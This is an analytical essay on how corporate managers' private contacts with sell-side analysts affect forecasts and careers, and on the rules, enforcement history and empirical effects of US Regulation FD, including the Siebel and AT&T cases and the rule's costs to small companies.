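Analysts with the favoured pattern scored about 6.5 points higher than all other analysts as a group. Ke and Yu found that an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the use of the pattern typically varied, was worth 2.86 points. A one-standard-deviation increase in experience with a company was worth only 0.41 points. The pattern's advantage was still modest in absolute terms. The average observation came from a company with about 21 analysts, where moving up one place is worth 5 points, so the favoured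 pattern was worth a little more than one place.

Ke and Yu next tested whether these analysts were more likely to keep their jobs. They counted an analyst as fired if he or she moved from a large brokerage to a small one or disappeared permanently from the IBES forecast database. By this definition, 15% of analysts lost their jobs in an average year. For each analyst, Ke and Yu calculated the share of companies on which the analyst's forecasts went from optimistic to pessimistic. When that share was one standard deviation (about 25 percentage points) higher, the risk of losing the job was 0.99 percentage points lower, or about 14% instead of 15%.

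Accuracy protected analysts much more. An increase of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with a 3.91-point lower risk. But Ke and Yu had already controlled for that year's accuracy, so the 0.99-point reduction came on top of any benefit from it. They suggest that employers value an analyst's relationship with management because it should lead to better forecasts in future.

The results were stronger where one would expect managers and analysts to gain most from cooperating. Ke and Yu looked separately at companies where insiders had sold many shares and at companies where analysts disagreed widely about earnings. For companies with both features, the gain in accuracy rose from 2.86 to 3.33 points. For analysts covering them, the reduction in the risk of job loss rose from 0.99 to 1.45 points.

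Ke and Yu also compared analysts at investment banks with analysts at brokerages that had never earned anything from investment banking. The effects were no stronger at the banks. The wish to win banking deals therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though they could not rule it out as a partial one for analysts at banks.

Three-quarters of observations did not show the pattern, which is odd if it benefited analysts. Some analysts may have refused on principle, and managers with no shares to sell had less reason to encourage it. Managers also cannot give every analyst an advantage over the others, and Ke and Yu argue that they would favour analysts with influence over investors. Consistent with this, analysts who used the pattern more than the median were more often All-Stars (13.3%, compared with 10.4% of those who used it less), and they tended to be more experienced and to work for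 larger brokerages. But influential analysts may also be better at their jobs, and better analysts should be quicker to lower a forecast that has become too high.

### Did the pattern really buy information?

The main weakness of the accuracy test is that Ke and Yu used an analyst's last forecast to decide both whether the analyst ended the year pessimistic and how accurate the analyst was. Suppose Larkfield publicly warns in November that orders are weak. An attentive analyst cuts a forecast from $2.30 to $2.09, while a distracted one cuts only to $2.20. Larkfield then reports $2.10. The attentive analyst shows the favoured pattern and is more accurate, while the distracted one is optimistic all year and less accurate, even though managers did neither of them a favour. If companies were steering everyone towards a number they could just beat, analysts who listened to public guidance would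 finish with forecasts that were very close but slightly low.

Two of Ke and Yu's checks answer part of this objection. Their result held when they controlled for the accuracy of each analyst's first forecast, so the successful analysts were not just better from the start. It also held when they excluded final forecasts that were exactly right, which they had classed as pessimistic. Neither check separates the effect of private help from that of following public news closely during the year.

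A better check is the following year, when the analyst issues new forecasts. Analysts who had used the pattern were still very slightly more accurate then, even after Ke and Yu allowed for their earlier accuracy. An analyst who had used it at every company would score about 1 point higher, out of 100, than one who had used it at none. In the quarterly data, the difference was indistinguishable from chance. If managers were rewarding these analysts with privileged information, most of the benefit did not last into the next year.

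The evidence on jobs has a different problem, which is that the database does not record why analysts left. Nearly all the analysts counted as fired had disappeared from the database, and demotions to smaller brokerages accounted for only 1.2 percentage points of the 15%. Some of those who disappeared may have retired or taken better-paid jobs at hedge funds. Less accurate analysts were more likely to disappear, which suggests that many departures were involuntary but does not show how many. Ke and Yu acknowledge that they could not verify the measure.

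Some of the results on insider selling and hard-to-forecast earnings also depended on how Ke and Yu measured these variables. They compared the top quarter of companies on each measure with the rest. Moving the cut-off to the top third or the top fifth made little difference, but the extra effects became insignificant when they used the full range of values. They preferred cut-offs because a few extreme companies could distort the full range. Still, these results tied the pattern most closely to managers' motives, and they would be more convincing if they had held under both methods.

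There is also direct evidence against the idea that managers punished unfavourable analysts by giving them less information. Huang, Willis and Zang studied more than 500,000 forecasts from 1985 to 1997. According to Francis and colleagues, the study found that analysts who had issued significantly unfavourable reports on a company later became more accurate about it, while those who had issued favourable reports became less accurate. Retaliation should produce the opposite result. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Chen and Matsumoto's, that analysts who upgraded a stock gained more accuracy than those who downgraded it. The two studies cover several of the same years, so at least one of the results probably reflects something other than access.

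Pleasing managers can make forecasts less accurate. Feng and McVay (2010), in *Analysts' Incentives to Overweight Management Guidance When Revising Their Short-Term Earnings Forecasts*, studied how analysts responded to companies' public earnings guidance from 1994 to 2005. When a company would announce a share offering within a year, analysts gave its guidance 27% more weight than they otherwise would have, which made their forecast errors 40% larger. On average, only analysts whose employers could win the job of selling the new shares gave the guidance this extra weight, and those who relied on it most tended to work for the banks that won the job.

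Feng and McVay's analysts gave up accuracy and received banking business, whereas Ke and Yu's apparently gained accuracy. Both can be true, because managers have more than one thing to offer. Feng and McVay's analysts also revised their forecasts too far in whichever direction managers guided them. An analyst who depends on managers may therefore not look optimistic in the weeks before results, and may just have a forecast unusually close to what the company wants.

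Ke and Yu doubted that Regulation FD would end managers' influence over analysts completely, because companies could still give them minor details in private.

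## What does Regulation FD require, and how has it been enforced?

Under Regulation FD, a US public company that gives analysts or investors important information must also give it to the public. Companies may still talk to analysts in private and choose which analysts to talk to. The SEC has enforced the rule in bursts. It settled its first cases, lost in court in 2005 and then brought no new case for four years. *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2025) finds that analysts' reports moved share prices more during those years than before, which suggests that managers were telling analysts more.

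### Why the SEC acted

The disclosures that troubled the SEC were mostly early warnings about quarterly sales or earnings. Such figures predictably move a share price, so a fund that heard on Monday that sales were poor could sell its shares to people who wouldn't find out until Thursday. The SEC cited press reports alleging that Pepsi Bottling had given a select group an early look at its data in May 2000, and that the clothing retailer Abercrombie & Fitch might have leaked news of sluggish sales the previous October. The SEC added that some of these reports may not have involved important information.

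Before Regulation FD, two Supreme Court decisions had limited the use of insider-trading law against selective disclosure to analysts. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Court held that trading on better information than other people have is fraud only if the trader also breached a duty of trust. *Dirks v. SEC* (1983) applied this to an analyst, Raymond Dirks, who had learned from a former insider about fraud at an insurance company and told his clients. The Court held that someone who receives inside information has to refrain from trading only if the insider breached a duty by disclosing it. That depends on whether the insider gained personally, for example through money or a better reputation that would bring in future earnings.

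A finance chief who briefs an analyst by phone usually receives no payment and can say the call served the company. In 1991 the SEC settled a case against a corporate officer who, it alleged, had tipped analysts to protect and enhance his reputation. But very few cases followed *Dirks*, and many lawyers thought the decision gave considerable protection to managers, analysts and the analysts' clients, as the SEC acknowledged when it proposed Regulation FD. The regulation avoids this problem because the SEC based it on its power to decide what companies must disclose to the public, rather than treating selective disclosure as fraud.

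The SEC worried that analysts were slanting their reports, and that managers might delay public announcements so they would have information to give analysts whose favour they wanted. It predicted that under the rule analysts could give their honest opinions without fear of losing valuable information to competitors who wrote more favourable reports. The Securities Industry Association, which represented brokerages, disputed how much this benefit was worth.

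### Who may not tell whom

The rule applied to about 13,000 companies when the SEC adopted it. It exempts foreign governments and most foreign companies whose shares trade in the US. Within a company, it covers directors, executives, investor-relations and public-relations officers, and anyone else who regularly talks to investors or market professionals. A store manager who tells a visiting analyst that business is slow would not normally trigger the rule, but a finance chief who told the manager to pass on the news would be responsible for the disclosure.

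The SEC had first proposed to cover disclosures to anyone outside the company. Lawyers and business groups objected that this would interfere with ordinary conversations with customers, suppliers and regulators. The final rule covers four groups of recipients:

- brokers and dealers and the people who work for them, including sell-side analysts
- investment advisers and large institutional fund managers
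- investment funds, including hedge funds
- shareholders whom the company could reasonably expect to trade on what they hear.

Journalists are not on the list, and neither are government agencies.

### What counts as important, and how fast it must come out

The rule covers only material nonpublic information. The courts treat information as material if a reasonable shareholder would be quite likely to care about it when deciding whether to invest. Information is nonpublic if the company has not made it available to investors generally. The SEC listed subjects that deserve care, including earnings, mergers, new products, the gain or loss of a contract, and changes of management or auditor. It declined to say that any of them is always material, because a new contract may transform one company and barely matter to another.

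Regulation FD came with a special warning about earnings forecasts. A manager has probably broken the rule if they privately tell an analyst, directly or through a hint whose meaning is clear, that earnings will be higher than, lower than, or even the same as analysts expect.

Managers may still share an immaterial detail, even if it completes an analyst's mosaic of evidence, as long as the company did not know it would. The company may not, however, break an important fact into small pieces and disclose them one by one. The SEC wanted to leave room for analysts who learn more than others because they work harder or understand the business better. But the same allowance gives analysts who can talk to managers an advantage over those who cannot.

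The deadline for publishing depends on what the speaker knew. If the speaker knew that the information was material and nonpublic, or was reckless in not knowing, the company must publish it at the same time. Otherwise, it must publish promptly once a senior official realises that such information was disclosed. "Promptly" means within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. For example, a company that discovers an unintentional disclosure on Friday evening has until the market opens on Monday.

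A company can publish information by filing a Form 8-K with the SEC or by another method that reaches the public broadly. For quarterly results, the SEC suggested a press release, followed by a conference call that anyone can listen to. It noted that the company does not have to let every listener ask questions, so an analyst may hear the whole call without getting to ask one.

If a manager wrongly judges that a fact is immaterial, the company is liable only if the judgement was reckless, meaning that no reasonable person in the same position would have made it. The SEC said it would be more lenient about an answer to a surprise question than about a written statement. Repeated misjudgements would make the excuse less believable.

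Companies may also give material information privately to people who owe them a duty of trust, such as their lawyers, accountants and investment bankers. This exclusion does not cover analysts at the same investment bank. Companies may also tell anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. An oral agreement is enough, and a company that has disclosed something by mistake can ask for one afterwards, provided the listener has not yet traded or told anyone. Confidentiality agreements are of limited use to sell-side analysts because their job is to publish. Most communications connected with a registered share offering are also exempt, because other securities laws govern them.

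Only the SEC can enforce the rule. It can seek a fine or a court order, order a company to stop violating the rule, and pursue the individuals responsible. Investors cannot sue for fraud merely because a company failed to make a disclosure that Regulation FD required, but they can sue if the conduct also broke another law.

### A private call at Larkfield Pumps

Suppose Reyes, who has downgraded Larkfield to a hold, phones its finance chief three weeks before the annual results. Analysts expect earnings of $2.10 a share, but the finance chief knows the figure will be about $1.95. The table shows how the rule would probably apply to several things the finance chief might do.

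| What the finance chief does | Likely position under Regulation FD |
|---|---|
| Points out that Reyes has copied last year's depreciation figure wrongly from the published accounts | Allowed, because the figure is public |
| Explains how a factory schedules its maintenance | Allowed if the detail is immaterial, even if it helps Reyes work out that output has fallen |
| Says that $2.10 looks too high | Violation unless Larkfield publishes the information at the same time |
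| Avoids numbers but suggests that Reyes reread a competitor's profit warning "before finalising the model" | Probably a violation, because the meaning is clear |
| Lets slip that a large customer has cancelled its contract, without realising that this is still secret | Larkfield must publish promptly once a senior official realises the mistake, unless Reyes agrees in time to keep it confidential |
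| Refuses to take the call because of the downgrade | Allowed |

The last row matters most for an analyst who is thinking of turning negative on a stock. Regulation FD limits what a company may tell analysts privately, but it does not give them a right to access or forbid the company to retaliate. The SEC tried to make retaliation less harmful to the analyst by barring companies from privately giving material information to competitors who still had access. Larkfield can refuse Reyes's calls for a year and give Tan, who upgraded the stock, an hour every month without breaking the rule, as long as Tan hears only immaterial details.

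### The exclusion for credit-rating agencies

The original rule also exempted disclosures to credit-rating agencies, which assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. A company could give an agency material information, even without a confidentiality agreement, if the information was solely for developing a rating and the agency published its ratings. Standard & Poor's and Moody's had both asked for an exemption.

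The SEC said it agreed because it knew of no incidents of selective disclosure involving rating agencies, and because it thought an agency resembled a newspaper more than a brokerage, since its ratings were public. Analysts' reports typically went to a limited, mostly paying audience. Some commenters thought the exclusion unfair to analysts, who had to work without the same information. In effect, the SEC was willing to let an agency see confidential material if it published its ratings. Publication addressed the concern that a few investors would profit from the information, but it did not stop a company from favouring an agency that rated it generously.

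In the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, Congress ordered the SEC to remove the exclusion for credit rating agencies, and the SEC did so that autumn. The Act was Congress's main response to the financial crisis, in which highly rated mortgage securities had failed on a large scale. The change mattered less in practice than it might appear to, because a company could still share nonpublic information with an agency that expressly agreed to keep it confidential.

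### The objections, and how the SEC answered them

The proposal drew nearly 6,000 comment letters. Most came from individual investors, who almost all supported it. Brokerages, law firms and some companies agreed that selective disclosure was wrong but disliked the rule.

Critics mainly feared that Regulation FD would chill disclosure. If managers couldn't tell which facts were material, they might stop talking informally to anyone, and investors would get less information and more surprises. The SEC narrowed the rule in response. It reduced the list of people the rule covered, stated that a breach would not count as fraud, and protected honest mistakes about materiality. It also dropped a penalty that would have barred offenders from using a quicker way to issue shares. The SEC argued that companies would keep talking because investors demand information and companies want to promote themselves.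 Neither side could measure the chilling effect in 2000, though researchers later tried to.

The American Bar Association thought materiality was too complex a standard for a manager to apply during a conversation. Other critics wanted a fixed list of forbidden subjects. The SEC replied by citing a Supreme Court ruling that a clear rule is easier to follow but will always cover some immaterial facts and miss some material ones. When it proposed the regulation, the SEC had suggested that companies could limit who speaks to analysts, keep records of private calls and delay answering difficult questions until they had taken advice. Several commenters said that only the first suggestion was practical.

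Some critics wanted the SEC to rely on voluntary guidelines or to bring insider-trading cases against the worst offenders. The SEC answered that people had often criticised it for making new law through prosecutions, and that winning fraud cases over selective disclosure would frighten companies far more than the rule would. The Securities Industry Association argued that analysts who compete for private information are better at finding bad news that managers would rather hide. The SEC disagreed, saying that analysts could still compete through hard work and skill, but it did not address the possibility that some bad news comes out only in private conversation.

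The free-speech objection became prominent later, when the US Chamber of Commerce (a business lobby) and others argued in the Siebel case that the rule unconstitutionally restricted what companies could say. The SEC had not discussed this objection when it explained the final rule. One answer is that Regulation FD lets a company say anything, as long as it says it to everyone. In practice, though, a manager who isn't ready to make a public announcement has to stay silent, which is why critics regarded the rule as a restriction on speech.

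### The first cases and the Siebel defeat

The SEC's six early enforcement actions all ended in settlements, so no judge reviewed its interpretation of the rule. In one, the software company Siebel Systems paid a $250,000 penalty in 2002 and accepted an order not to break the rule again, as Treasury & Risk (2005) reported. Another concerned the drug company Schering-Plough, whose chief executive met analysts and portfolio managers from four institutional investors in Boston in the autumn of 2002, and then about 25 more at a private meeting that week while investors were selling the shares. The SEC also investigated Motorola, where a senior official had told analysts about quarterly sales and orders in private phone calls.

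In 2004 the SEC sued Siebel again, and this time the company contested the suit. According to Ali and colleagues, Siebel had been publicly gloomy about its business before its finance chief, Kenneth Goldman, met privately with the fund manager Alliance Capital in New York and attended an invitation-only dinner hosted by Morgan Stanley. The SEC alleged that he was noticeably more optimistic at both.

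Immediately after the first meeting, two Alliance portfolio managers ordered 114,200 Siebel shares for funds that had not held the stock for about a year. A Morgan Stanley salesman told a client that the bank's analyst thought "the body language was positive". Siebel's share price rose 8%, and trading volume was nearly double its daily average for the previous 12 months.

On September 1, 2005, Judge George Daniels dismissed the case. He found Goldman's private statements equivalent in substance to what Siebel had already said in public. He held that the rule does not stop managers from giving a positive or negative impression based on public information, and that a jump in the share price is relevant to whether a statement was material but cannot prove it alone. He criticised the SEC for "excessively scrutinizing vague general comments", according to WilmerHale's *Corporate and Securities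 Law Update* (2005), and warned that this could discourage disclosure. Because the case failed on these grounds, he did not have to decide the free-speech question.

The judge was right that a company can hardly control every word its finance chief, Goldman, uses at dinner. But investors who had avoided the stock for a year evidently thought they had learned something from him. They could have been wrong, or responding more to his manner than to his words. The SEC had said that Regulation FD covers implied guidance if its meaning is clear. The ruling made this hard to enforce, because private meetings are rarely transcribed and there is no record of a speaker's hopeful tone.

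### What happened after the SEC lost

If the threat of enforcement had been keeping managers quiet, they should have told analysts more once that threat weakened. Ali and colleagues looked for this in share prices. They took 3,065 stocks over the 505 trading days from September 2004 to August 2006, a year on each side of the ruling. For each day they recorded how far the price moved in either direction, and whether an analyst had published a forecast or recommendation around then. They set aside analysts' reports issued within two days after the company's own announcements, since those reports might merely repeat them. Their basic model was

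price movement = *a* + *b* × company news + *c* × analyst report + *d* × after ruling + *e* × (analyst report × after ruling).

Here "company news", "analyst report" and "after ruling" each equal 1 when they apply and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *c* is the extra movement on days with an analyst's report, and *e* is the change in that extra movement after the ruling. The extra movement rose by 0.09 percentage points, or nearly three cents on a $30 share. Companies' own announcements moved prices by an extra 0.76 points, or about 23 cents, so the increase was small. But it was an average over all analysts' reports, most of which probably contained nothing from a private meeting.

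Several checks support the link with the ruling. No similar rise occurred around two made-up ruling dates, January 1, 2005, and May 1, 2006. Foreign companies whose shares trade in the US as depositary receipts are exempt from Regulation FD, and they showed no significant rise. The rise was larger when analysts mentioned a recent meeting with management and when they published shortly before the company made a Regulation FD filing. It was smaller at companies that regularly gave public earnings guidance and so had less reason to give it privately.

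These checks are weaker than the main result. The overall increase is far too large to be chance, but most of the comparisons that tie it to Regulation FD or to private meetings only just reach statistical significance, and the one for companies with regular guidance falls slightly short of the usual threshold. Only about 2% of days with analyst reports had one that mentioned a meeting. Before the ruling, those reports had moved prices less than others. The study's explanation is that managers who let something slip may have discouraged analysts from mentioning the meeting. That is possible, but it is a guess, because nobody recorded those conversations.

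The extra information seems to have been mostly good news. Managers may prefer to share good news privately because investors can sue over public optimism that turns out to be wrong. Allee and colleagues (2022), whose study Ali and colleagues discuss, also found signs of more selective disclosure after the ruling, but their evidence came from institutional investors who sold before bad news. Both findings could be true, since companies may tell analysts and fund managers different things.

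Ali and colleagues also surveyed 76 law-firm partners and interviewed three. The lawyers generally thought the ruling had made managers less afraid of private conversations. Their view fits the price evidence, though they were recalling a case from many years earlier.

The effect appeared to last until the SEC started bringing cases again. In September 2009 it charged the finance chief of American Commercial Lines, a barge operator. In 2010 it acted against Presstek, a printing-equipment company, and its chief executive, and then against Office Depot, which had made a series of one-to-one calls to analysts. Compared with the year before the ruling, the extra price movement around analysts' reports was 0.19 points higher from September 2005 to September 2009, and no different from then until the end of 2019.

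The financial crisis makes these longer comparisons less convincing. In 2008 almost any news moved share prices more than usual, which may be why the four-year figure is twice the first-year one. Markets also grew calmer in 2009, about when the SEC resumed its cases. The first-year result does not have this problem, so the evidence that the court defeat changed what managers said is stronger than the evidence that new cases changed it back. If the study is right, private access became more valuable when enforcement weakened, and analysts had more to lose by offending managers, even though the rule's text had not changed.

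### AT&T and the latest enforcement

In March 2021 the SEC brought the largest Regulation FD case, against AT&T and three of its investor-relations executives. It alleged that AT&T realised in early 2016 that weak smartphone sales would leave its quarterly revenue below analysts' forecasts, and that the executives then phoned analysts at about 20 firms, one by one, and gave them internal sales figures. The analysts cut their forecasts, and AT&T's reported revenue came in slightly above the new consensus. Richardson and colleagues had found similar forecast-lowering in data from the 1990s.

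AT&T argued that the figures were not material, partly because it made little profit on phones. In September 2022 a federal judge in New York refused to decide the case for either side without a trial. AT&T settled that December for $6.25 million, the largest penalty under the rule but a trivial amount for a company of its size. Each executive paid $25,000, and none of the defendants admitted wrongdoing. The SEC had stronger evidence than in the Siebel case, because it had specific numbers and a series of analysts who changed their forecasts after a call.

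A different kind of case has since arisen over social media posts. In September 2024 the betting company DraftKings agreed to pay $200,000 after its public-relations firm praised the company's growth on the chief executive's personal accounts before DraftKings told all investors about it.

Enforcement in general has since fallen sharply. The SEC brought 348 actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The article also reports that the agency's leaders regard the year as a starting point and don't measure success by the number of cases. Actions against public companies fell by 71%, according to Randall's *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (2026). The SEC now puts fraud ahead of technical violations, a choice that the lawyer Gerald Hodgkins criticised in *SEC's History Undercuts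 Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*.

That choice probably makes Regulation FD a low priority, since the SEC designed it not to be a fraud rule. Judging by the evidence from 2005, managers who notice this may share more information with analysts they like.

### The proposal to end compulsory quarterly reports

In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one interim report a year, on a new Form 10-S, instead of three quarterly ones (*Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). The proposal would leave Regulation FD in place but could change how much it matters. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that groups representing investment advisers, financial planners and analysts warned that the change would widen information gaps and raise costs.

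The proposal was still pending in August. By then it had drawn more than 200,000 comments, 99% of them opposed, according to Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a page from a campaign against the change. The campaign expected the SEC to go ahead anyway.

Many companies might keep announcing quarterly results voluntarily, because investors want them. At a company that stopped, managers could know things for up to six months before they appeared in the accounts. They still could not share material facts privately. But an analyst piecing together small details would have fewer published figures to work from, so access to the finance chief would be more valuable.

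## Did the rule level access to information, and at what cost?

Regulation FD probably removed much of the advantage that well-connected analysts had over others. After October 2000, analysts' reports moved share prices less, and analysts who had gone to the same university as a company's executives no longer made better recommendations on that company than other analysts did. Large companies began to tell the public more, but small companies mostly did not, and many of them lost analysts. The rule took effect during the collapse of technology shares, and researchers disagree about how much of the change it caused.

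### What well-connected analysts lost

If managers were giving analysts news that investors lacked, analysts' reports should have moved share prices less once the rule cut off that news. Gintschel and Markov tested this in *The Effectiveness of Regulation Fd* by measuring how far share prices moved, in either direction, when analysts published forecasts and recommendations in the year before the rule took effect on October 23, 2000, and in the year after. The movement was 32% smaller after the rule in their working paper (2002) and 28% smaller in the published version (2005).

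Investors may also have been paying less attention to analysts because the technology stocks those analysts favoured had just crashed. Gintschel and Markov therefore checked where the drop was largest, and found that it varied with features of brokerages and stocks that were associated with selective disclosure before the rule. This evidence is less decisive than it seems because, as *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation* (Leuz and Wysocki, 2015) notes, the drop came mostly from growth companies, whose shares fell hardest in the crash. Better evidence came five years later, when there was no crash under way. Ali and colleagues found that analysts' reports began to move prices more again when the SEC lost the Siebel case.

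Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010), in *Sell‐Side School Ties*, used a shared educational background between an analyst and a company's senior officers as a sign of access, one that nobody could change in response to the rule. Before the rule, analysts' recommendations earned 9.36% a year more when the analyst had such a tie to the company. Afterwards the difference was nearly zero. In the UK, which Cohen and colleagues chose because its rules on selective disclosure had not changed, the premium stayed large throughout.

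The premium for shared schooling disappeared after Regulation FD. An analyst who knew the finance chief at university may be a better judge of what that person says in public, but that advantage doesn't depend on private calls and would have survived the rule. The technology crash is also an unlikely explanation for the disappearance, because British technology shares collapsed too. Of all the evidence that the rule took something away from favoured analysts, I find this the hardest to explain in another way.

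Analysts' accuracy also converged. Mohanram and Sunder sorted analysts into four groups by their accuracy from 1997 to November 1999. They measured each group's average error, as a percentage of the share price, in eight months before the rule and the matching eight months after it.

| Accuracy in 1997–1999 | Average error before the rule | Average error after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Best quarter | 0.19% | 0.38% |
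| Second quarter | 0.22% | 0.38% |
| Third quarter | 0.25% | 0.38% |
| Worst quarter | 0.30% | 0.42% |

After the rule, the best group's lead over the worst shrank from about 3 cents to 1 cent on a $30 share, and the remaining gap could have been due to chance. Before it, the best group had more analysts from top-ten investment banks (43.6%, against 32.3% of the worst group) and more All-Stars (34.9% against 24.2%), whose calls managers would probably return first.

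Findlay and Mathew found a similar convergence, with the more accurate analysts getting worse after the rule and the less accurate ones improving. Some of this convergence could be luck evening out, a problem that Mohanram and Sunder's design mostly avoids because the old ranking still held in the first test period. The slump is harder to rule out as an explanation, because when earnings collapse without warning, every analyst misses by a lot and differences in skill or access barely show.

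Kellogg Insight's *Savvy Financial Analysts Adapt to Regulation ‘Fair Disclosure’* (2007) summarises the longer, published version of the study. In that version, big brokerages as a group lost their lead, but their All-Stars seem to have kept theirs. The typical analyst at a big bank may have relied partly on the bank's connections, while the stars were good at the job, or the stars may still have had better access.

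Agrawal and Chadha (2002), in *Who is Afraid of Reg FD?*, found that analysts' rankings became somewhat more stable after the rule. They had reasoned that if managers always helped the same weak analysts, ending the help would shuffle the rankings. If managers helped different analysts at different times, ending it would remove noise and make the rankings steadier. The result therefore suggests that the help had shifted from one analyst to another. This would happen if managers rewarded whoever had lately been friendly, or if they gave out hints at random.

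### Did forecasts get worse?

In a 2001 survey by the Association for Investment Management and Research, a professional body, about 70% of sell-side analysts reported less contact with top managers since the rule took effect, and 80% said companies were giving less earnings guidance.

To see whether this hurt analysts' forecasts, Agrawal and Chadha compared the first three quarters under the rule with the same quarters in the previous three to five years. They used each analyst's latest forecast within a window of about two months, so that nobody looked better just because they had waited longer. Forecasts became less accurate and more spread out. *Who Is Afraid of Reg FD?* (Agrawal, Chadha and Chen, 2006) extended the data to nearly ten years and found the same two changes. Accuracy fell most at small companies and in forecasts made early. The increase in spread grew with time, whereas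 an effect of the 2001 recession alone should have faded.

Mohanram and Sunder reached a different conclusion from numbers that at first looked similar. Analysts' average forecast error rose from 4.9 cents a share to 6.2 cents after the rule, but the median error hardly changed, so a minority of very large errors must have produced most of the rise. When they controlled for how much each company's earnings had surprised analysts, the effect of the rule disappeared.

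It is hard to decide whether to control for economic shocks. Suppose orders at Larkfield Pumps fall sharply in early 2001. Two years earlier, the finance chief would have warned analysts by phone, and they would have cut their forecasts before the results. Under the rule, the finance chief keeps quiet and the results surprise everyone. Researchers who control for shocks will attribute the whole miss to the economy, even though the silence caused part of it, but if they omit the control, they will attribute the recession's effects to the rule. Eames and Glover's correction for reported earnings raised a similar difficulty.

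The results also depend on the unit of measurement. Agrawal and Chadha divided each error by the company's share price. If Larkfield's shares fall from $40 to $20, a four-cent miss rises from 0.1% of the price to 0.2%, even though the forecast is no worse. In *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital*, Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2004) demonstrated the problem with a simulation in which each company's errors, in cents, were the same after the rule as before it. They still found an increase once they divided by the share price. Mohanram and Sunder's averages show a similar distortion, with errors up 77% as a share of the price but only 27% in cents.

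Gomes and colleagues instead divided errors by book equity per share, an accounting value that does not swing with the market. They found no overall change in errors, but a rise at small companies and a fall at big ones. This partly reconciles the studies, because the result depends on how many small companies are in the sample. The published version of Mohanram and Sunder's study included only companies with at least four forecasts both before and after the rule, which excludes most of the companies where one would expect the damage.

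Even if accuracy held up, analysts may have been working differently. Mohanram and Sunder used a model that separates what analysts know in common from what each has found out alone. It relies on the fact that people who use the same source make the same mistakes. If *V* is the average squared error of a single forecast, *C* is the part that all analysts share and *D* is the part that differs between them, then

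common precision = *C* / *V*² and private precision = *D* / *V*².

Suppose *V* is 100, of which 60 is shared and 40 is individual. Common precision is then 0.006 and private precision is 0.004. If the split becomes 50 and 50, both precisions are 0.005. The forecasts are as accurate as before, but more of that accuracy comes from analysts' own work.

In Mohanram and Sunder's early results, the precision of analysts' common information fell after Regulation FD, the precision of their private information rose, and total precision stayed about the same. In the published version, common precision held steady and private precision rose. Sunder gave the example of an analyst who can no longer get quarterly sales from a contact at a retailer, so visits the shops and counts customers instead.

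The model assumes that analysts publish their honest best estimates. Ke and Yu's work gives reason to doubt this for the years before the rule. If managers had been nudging analysts towards the same forecast, one the company could beat, forecasts would have bunched together for reasons unrelated to what analysts knew. When the nudging stopped, forecasts would have spread out, and the model could wrongly attribute the spread to new research by analysts.

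### What companies told the public instead

The SEC had expected companies to publish what they used to say in private, and two 2003 studies found that companies were issuing more earnings guidance to the public. *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment* (Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang, 2003) found that, after the rule took effect, share prices shortly before an earnings announcement were closer to their post-announcement level than they used to be, so investors seem to have known at least as much in advance as they had previously. It found no reliable change in the size or spread of analysts' errors. Bailey, Li, Mao and Zhong (2003) found more disagreement among analysts, according to Gomes and colleagues, but no increase in price swings around results after allowing for other influences.

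Gomes and colleagues found that the proportion of quarters in which a company said something publicly about its future earnings doubled after the rule, from 14.9% to 30.6%. That increase is a little misleading, because most of the additional statements came out with the previous quarter's results, when investors were already getting plenty of news. An early warning is more useful near the end of the quarter. Big companies gave one then in 18.1% of quarters, up from 10.1%, and medium-sized companies in 14.6%, up from 9.6%. Small companies gave no more than before.

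Critics had also predicted that share prices would become more volatile, because news would come out in bursts instead of gradually through analysts. Prices were more volatile in the last quarter of 2000 than a year earlier, but Heflin and Subramanyam (2002), in *Stock Return Volatility Before and After Regulation FD*, doubted that the rule was responsible. Prices had begun to move more when companies issued public warnings and less when they announced the actual results, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

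Trading costs also help show whether some investors still knew more than others. A dealer who suspects that the other side has inside news protects itself by widening the bid-ask spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices. Eleswarapu, Thompson and Venkataraman found in *The Impact of Regulation Fair Disclosure* that spreads on the New York Stock Exchange narrowed, and concluded that the overall flow of information had not changed. Sidhu and colleagues (2008) found that the part of the spread reflecting this suspicion grew on NASDAQ, which lists more small and technology companies. Leuz and Wysocki suggest that the different kinds of company may explain the disagreement.

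Some information may have reached investors through credit rating agencies instead, which were still exempt from the rule at the time. Jorion and colleagues (2005), whom Leuz and Wysocki cite, found that share prices reacted more strongly to rating changes after October 2000. A rating change could contain news that companies were no longer allowed to give analysts.

### The cost to small companies

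Gomes and colleagues made the strongest case that the rule did harm. They followed companies on the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ from 1997 to 2002 and divided them by size. After the rule, companies in the smaller half lost 17% of their analyst coverage on average, medium-sized companies lost 5%, and the biggest fifth gained 7%. These figures are adjusted for changes in each company's size, losses and share-price performance. The share of small companies' quarterly results that had at least one forecast fell from about 65% before the rule to close to 50% afterwards.

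Analysts may find a small company worth covering only if they receive private tips. Understanding a small company takes about as much time as understanding a large one, but clients trade far fewer of its shares, so the work earns little commission. The legal scholars Goshen and Parshomovsky compared selective disclosure by small companies to a patent, since a temporary monopoly on news rewards the analyst for following the company. After the rule ended that monopoly, some analysts apparently moved to bigger companies.

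Mohanram and Sunder reported that analysts moved in the opposite direction, from heavily followed companies to neglected ones. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Mohanram and Sunder's data had a four-forecast minimum. A "neglected" company in their sample therefore still had several analysts, and a company that lost all its analysts was excluded.

Gomes and colleagues also estimated what this cost small companies when they raised money. Investors demand a higher return on shares they consider riskier, and that return is the company's cost of capital. The estimate used a standard model of monthly returns:

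return above the risk-free rate = *a* + *b* × market + *s* × size factor + *h* × value factor.

The size factor is the monthly return on small stocks minus the return on big ones, and *s* measures how strongly a group of shares moves with it. For small companies, *s* rose from 0.46 before the rule to 1.18 after it. The size factor averaged 0.16% a month over the period, so an increase of about 0.71 in *s* adds roughly 0.11 percentage points a month, or 1.38 points a year, to the return investors want. A small company whose investors had wanted 10% a year would now have to offer about 11.4%.

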